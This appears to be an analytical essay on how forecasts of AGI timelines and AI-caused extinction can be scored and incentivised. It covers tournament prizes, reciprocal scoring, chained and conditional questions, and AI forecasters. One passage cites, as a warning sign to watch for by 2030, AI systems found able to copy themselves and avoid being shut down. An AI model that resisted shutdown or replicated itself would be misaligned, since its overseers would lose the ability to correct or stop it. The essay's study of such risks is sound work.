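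The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about long-term threats, especially AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The short-term results do little to settle this large disagreement. The experts' better record on AI should arguably count for more than their average performance, but four tests are too few to be strong evidence.

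Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still infer AGI dates decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track-record methods to long-horizon questions an open problem.

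### Why no record can show calibration on extinction

Waiting will eventually improve the evidence on how accurate forecasts of AGI dates are, but it won't do this for forecasts of extinction. Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often events happen, and in any record that a person can read, humanity has gone extinct zero times, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The forecaster who gave extinction the lowest probability will therefore always have the best score on it.

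Survival would be weak evidence even without this selection effect. If one forecaster put the risk at 1% and another put it at 10%, they gave survival probabilities of 99% and 90%. Survival to the deadline therefore improves the odds in favor of the first forecaster's view by a factor of only 1.1.

Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can in principle be checked. If the population fell by 10%, people could still look up the Ragnarök forecasts and see who had been right. Forecasters could likewise learn something about larger AI disasters from a record of smaller ones. But that record would test their estimates of extinction only if large disasters arise in much the same way as small ones.

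### Do the risk forecasts agree with each other?

The forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for outcomes. In an earlier set of Metaculus figures, the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 0.3%. The Community Predictions on the Ragnarök questions then implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. Both can be right only if about one in forty such collapses ends in extinction before 2100. In a third set of forecasts, the existential risk from AGI ranged from 9.3% to 50%, depending on when AGI arrives. Existential risk includes disasters that people survive, so these figures are compatible with the 0.3%, but only if almost all existential disasters leave survivors.

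The method of combining forecasts also made a large difference. On the same questions, the Metaculus Prediction implied a 3.7% chance of the 95% collapse, less than a third of the Community Prediction's figure.

The newer figures are closer together but still hard to reconcile. They put the chance that AI kills at least 95% of people this century at 2.6%, and the chance that it leaves fewer than 5,000 alive at 2%. This implies that about three-quarters of the AI catastrophes that kill at least 95% of people would kill practically everyone, whereas the older figures implied that extinction after a collapse was rare.

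The low figure for extinction fits with some users betting on survival, but a simpler explanation is that different people answer each question. Far more users have forecast on extinction before 2100 than on the Ragnarök questions, and those who seek out a series on catastrophes may be more worried than average. The medians can therefore conflict even if each user's forecasts are consistent. Metaculus could test this explanation by comparing the answers of users who forecast on both.

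## Can tournaments or indirect questions supply the missing incentive?

The most direct way to reward accuracy sooner is to offer cash for forecasts on AI questions that resolve soon. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prize money using Peer scores, which compare each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, squares the total, and awards prizes in proportion to the square. A negative total earns nothing. Three forecasters with totals of 100, 200 and 300 would get 7%, 29% and 64% of the money. A skipped question counts as zero, so squaring rewards people for forecasting early and on every question.

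Metaculus can also award a "spot" score, which usually counts only the forecast standing when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. Forecasters can't copy the crowd before then, so the score encourages independent judgment, but perhaps only briefly. The question about extinction within five years of AGI runs for more than eleven years, but its spot score was due one day after it opened.

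### Do prizes reward distorted forecasts?

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes for the top few places reward distorted forecasts, because finishing in the top three requires an exceptional score more than a good average. They simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. This forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. The gain from distorting one forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions.

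The 2024 rules partly meet this objection, since there is no longer a sudden drop in prize money below the top places. But squaring still rewards gambling when a forecaster's total is small. If the total from other questions is *A* and one more question adds *x*, the prize is proportional to

(*A* + *x*)² = *A*² + 2*Ax* + *x*².

The middle term rewards a high expected score and therefore honesty, while the last term rewards big swings in either direction. The middle term dominates when *A* is large.

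Suppose everyone in a tournament, including our forecaster, thinks an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% earns a Peer score of zero whatever happens. Reporting 99.9% earns +36 if the event happens and −570 if it doesn't. For a forecaster with a total of 100, the gamble raises the expected prize by about 29%, because the worst outcome is only to lose a small prize. For one with a total of 1,000, it lowers the expected prize by about 19%. (Both figures treat other people's totals as fixed.)

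Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. That seems right for the leaders, but someone who earned the site's median Peer score of +2 on every yes-or-no question would need 50 questions to reach a total of 100. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes under $50, which gives forecasters whose prize would fall just below that amount another reason to gamble.

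Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on at most 16% of the questions they forecast on. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realizing that it didn't benefit them. The 2024 rules don't fix this, because Peer scores on a question sum to zero and a useful comment mostly helps rivals.

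Even a perfectly designed tournament would pay only for short-term forecasts. People who study AI to win the tournament may also make better AGI forecasts, but the prize doesn't depend on those. If the near-zero correlations in the Forecasting Research Institute's data are typical, we also can't use tournament results to decide whose views on long-term risk to believe.

### Paying every forecast on the same date

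Forecasters who discount later rewards have a reason to favor outcomes that would resolve a question early. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on another platform, CSET-Foretell, who described this incentive in a question about antitrust suits against technology companies. The forecaster said that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No could come only in five years, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

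Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies for this problem and find drawbacks in all of them. One is to increase later rewards enough to offset the discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a score awarded in 54 years would have to be about 15 times as large as one awarded today. But people discount at different rates, so a bonus that led one forecaster to report honestly would push a more patient one toward late dates.

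Their preferred remedy is to award scores on a fixed date. Metaculus could ask whether AGI will have arrived by 1 January 2031 and award the scores on that day, even if AGI arrived in 2027. Forecasters would then receive their scores at the same time whether the answer was Yes or No, so impatience would give them no reason to favor either. A series of such questions for different years would approximate the full probability curve. Metaculus already pays tournament prizes after a fixed time.

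However, a fixed date in 2060 still gives people little reason to work hard today, and it gives no incentive to forecasters who expect AGI to kill them or make their points worthless. The public can also still admire an early success before the official score arrives.

A platform could instead stop scoring these questions. Forecasters would then have no scoring incentive to exaggerate, but also none to do research, and reputation would still matter. Finally, analysts could correct the published forecasts afterward. But raising the assumed discount rate from 5% to 10% would double the correction to the general AI date, from about two years to four. Nobody knows which rate to use, or how far forecasters act on it.

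### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting other skilled forecasters instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. Divide them into groups that can't communicate with each other.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of another group.
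4. Pay them according to how close they come.

The organizers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so this works even for extinction. The hope is that people will answer honestly because they expect others to. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) calls the most accurate answer the "stable Schelling point", the answer people would settle on if they couldn't talk to each other.

Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500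 million is stable. The method therefore depends on people believing that others are working hard.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group's prizes were drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, with lower values indicating more accurate forecasts.

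| Group | Error of central forecast | Error of full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both clearly beat the control group. On the full range of forecasts, which also included estimates of how high or low each quantity might go, reciprocal scoring did significantly worse than ordinary scoring (p = 0.03). This matters for extinction questions, which are entirely about an unlikely outcome.

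The experiment also tested an easier version of the method than having two similar groups guess each other's answers. As Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the participants predicted the answers of a better-informed panel, which was itself scored against real outcomes. For AI extinction, no panel has been scored against real outcomes, and people may not agree on who is better informed.

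### Does it reward guessing the consensus?

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of AI extinction is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. Under reciprocal scoring, the best report is 1%. If the forecaster cares equally about being right and about winning the prize, they report 10.5% in Karger and colleagues' model. The model normally avoids this problem by assuming that each person's own estimate is also their best guess of the average estimate, which isn't true of people who know they are in a minority.

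Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language does best to ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the team has only about a 0.5% chance of missing it. Sharing helps with facts, but much of the disagreement about AI extinction is over how to weigh arguments both sides already know.

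Lehmann's review gives some evidence for and against scoring people by comparing their answers with others'. In one experiment on low-probability events, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes. In another, players of a simple game were paid for how their reports matched others', and they soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People who got a flat fee were more truthful, but the experiment favored the flat fee because players had many rounds to learn and telling the truth took no effort. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend such methods yet.

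### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, used reciprocal scoring. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others, so participants had no direct reason to misstate their own views, but they also got no direct reward for accurate ones.

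The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The months of discussion did little to close this gap, even though, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Participants apparently learned what the other side thought but weren't convinced by it.

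Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median estimate of the risk of AI extinction was 0.088%. A high reciprocal score may not be a good reason to trust a forecaster more. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may know each other's opinions well.

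The incentives also didn't keep everyone involved. A commenter on the announcement said 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and gradually losing motivation, while another said the money was one reason to keep going.

### Forecasting the next forecast

In a chained forecast, people predict what probability forecasters will give at a later date, such as in five years. If forecasters are rational, their probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give then, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise they would expect to change their minds in a particular direction, and should do so now.

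For example, suppose there is a 25% chance that alarming evidence about AI will appear by 2031. Forecasters would put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% if it does and at 4% if it doesn't. Today's forecast should therefore be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. If a platform scored today's forecast in 2031 by its squared distance from the new forecast, reporting 8% would give the best expected score. If it used plain distance instead, reporting 4% would.

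Chained questions could work fairly well for AGI dates, since the last forecast in the chain can be scored when AGI arrives. But until then, they reward forecasters for predicting opinion. The median on the general AI question shifted more than three years later during 2025, then returned to its earlier date by December 2026. A chained question could have rewarded forecasters well for predicting a shift that soon reversed.

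For extinction, the chain rewards forecasts that are too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction in each of the fifteen five-year periods between now and about 2100, or 14% in total. A new panel meets at the start of each period and is paid for predicting the next panel's forecast. The last panel has only five years to consider, and it honestly reports 1% without being paid. The panel before it believes the remaining risk is about 2%, but it will be paid only if humanity survives to the next meeting, where the forecast will be 1%. It therefore does best by reporting 1%. The same reasoning applies to every earlier panel, so today's panel also does best by reporting 1%, even though it believes the risk is 14%.

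The chain leaves out the risk in every period except the last, and even that 1% depends on a panel that nobody can reward for honesty. If the last panel were paid according to whether humanity survived, it would do best to report the lowest probability allowed, and every earlier panel would copy it.

### Questions that assume AGI arrives

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI, such as how many people will live in poverty. Metaculus listed it with a prize pool of $0. Except where noted, the questions are conditional on AGI not causing human extinction. This neatly excludes the outcomes that nobody could score, but it also means that most of the answers give no information about the chance of extinction.

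The series is due to end in January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by about the start of 2031 for five years to pass before the series ends. If the series uses the same definition as the general AI question, the December 2026 median implies only a slightly better than even chance that AGI will arrive by then. If it doesn't, the usual rule for conditional questions would leave the forecasts unscored.

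If a question's condition is unlikely to be met, forecasters have less incentive to research it. That doesn't by itself make honesty a bad strategy, but the deadline can. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected 39.7% of the US population covered by the question to be employed five years after AGI. Suppose a forecaster expects 50% if AGI arrives before 2031, 30% if it arrives later, and 40% overall. If only early arrivals will be scored, the forecaster's best strategy is to answer 50%.

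The announcement *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* (2024) asked for comments as well as forecasts. Its author, who then worked at Metaculus, would mostly defer to the Community Prediction on short-term geopolitical questions, but wanted to see the reasoning behind certain long-term forecasts before giving them much weight. The lack of prizes may make forecasters more willing to share good arguments, since they lose no money by doing so.

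Readers can also easily mistake conditional forecasts for estimates of cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose them when an outbreak is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe that masks save lives.

The same could happen with a treaty to slow down AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous. If it is, a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. If it isn't, a treaty would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. If countries would sign with 80% probability in the dangerous case and 10% otherwise, the risk is about 14% if they sign and 3.5% if they don't. The treaty looks harmful even though it reduces the risk in both cases.

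Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That is the right question for a policymaker, but nobody can observe both outcomes, so scoring the answers would require something like reciprocal scoring.

### Near-term signs of later risk

Conditional trees use questions that will resolve soon to learn about long-term risks. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were and how much each outcome would change their estimates of that risk.

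The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change their estimate. A question about a shocking event scores low if the event is very unlikely. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about AI matching human intelligence.

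*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* identified another useful sign: whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. People worried about AI would become less worried if no such group found this by then. Skeptics typically wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities before changing their minds.

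These questions give forecasters a reason to study events that matter for long-term risk, but only part of the estimate can be scored. Suppose a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and the risk of extinction is 20% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. The total risk is 3.8%. A forecaster who wrongly gives the sign a 20% chance estimates the total at 5.6%, and can learn from the mistake in 2030. One who wrongly thinks the sign would imply a 40% risk estimates it at 5.8%, and may never discover the mistake.

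The results also rest on only eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check in 2030 whether forecasters updated as they said they would. If they did, that would show they predicted their own opinions well, but not that those opinions are right.

### Asking AI forecasters

AI systems can forecast without being paid, and a researcher can ask them thousands of related questions cheaply. Metaculus's risk forecasts conflict with one another, possibly because different people answer each question. Having a single AI system answer them all would help, and researchers could check whether its probabilities are consistent, though consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

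Developers mostly train and test AI forecasters on questions that resolve within months, so their record has the same gap as the human one. AI forecasters may also learn to predict events too early, even without being impatient. Suppose there are a hundred questions about whether various things will happen by 2035, and each can resolve No only at the deadline. Every question that has resolved by the end of 2026 will have resolved Yes, and a system trained on those answers would learn this bias. Hoga and Lehmann avoided the problem in their own data by leaving out questions whose deadlines had not yet passed, and developers could do the same.

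A better test would be to train a system only on text written before, say, 2010 and ask it about the following fifteen years. Researchers could score its long-term forecasts immediately, if no later information had leaked into the training text. This could show how well AI systems predict technology more than a decade ahead, but it would include no examples of human extinction.
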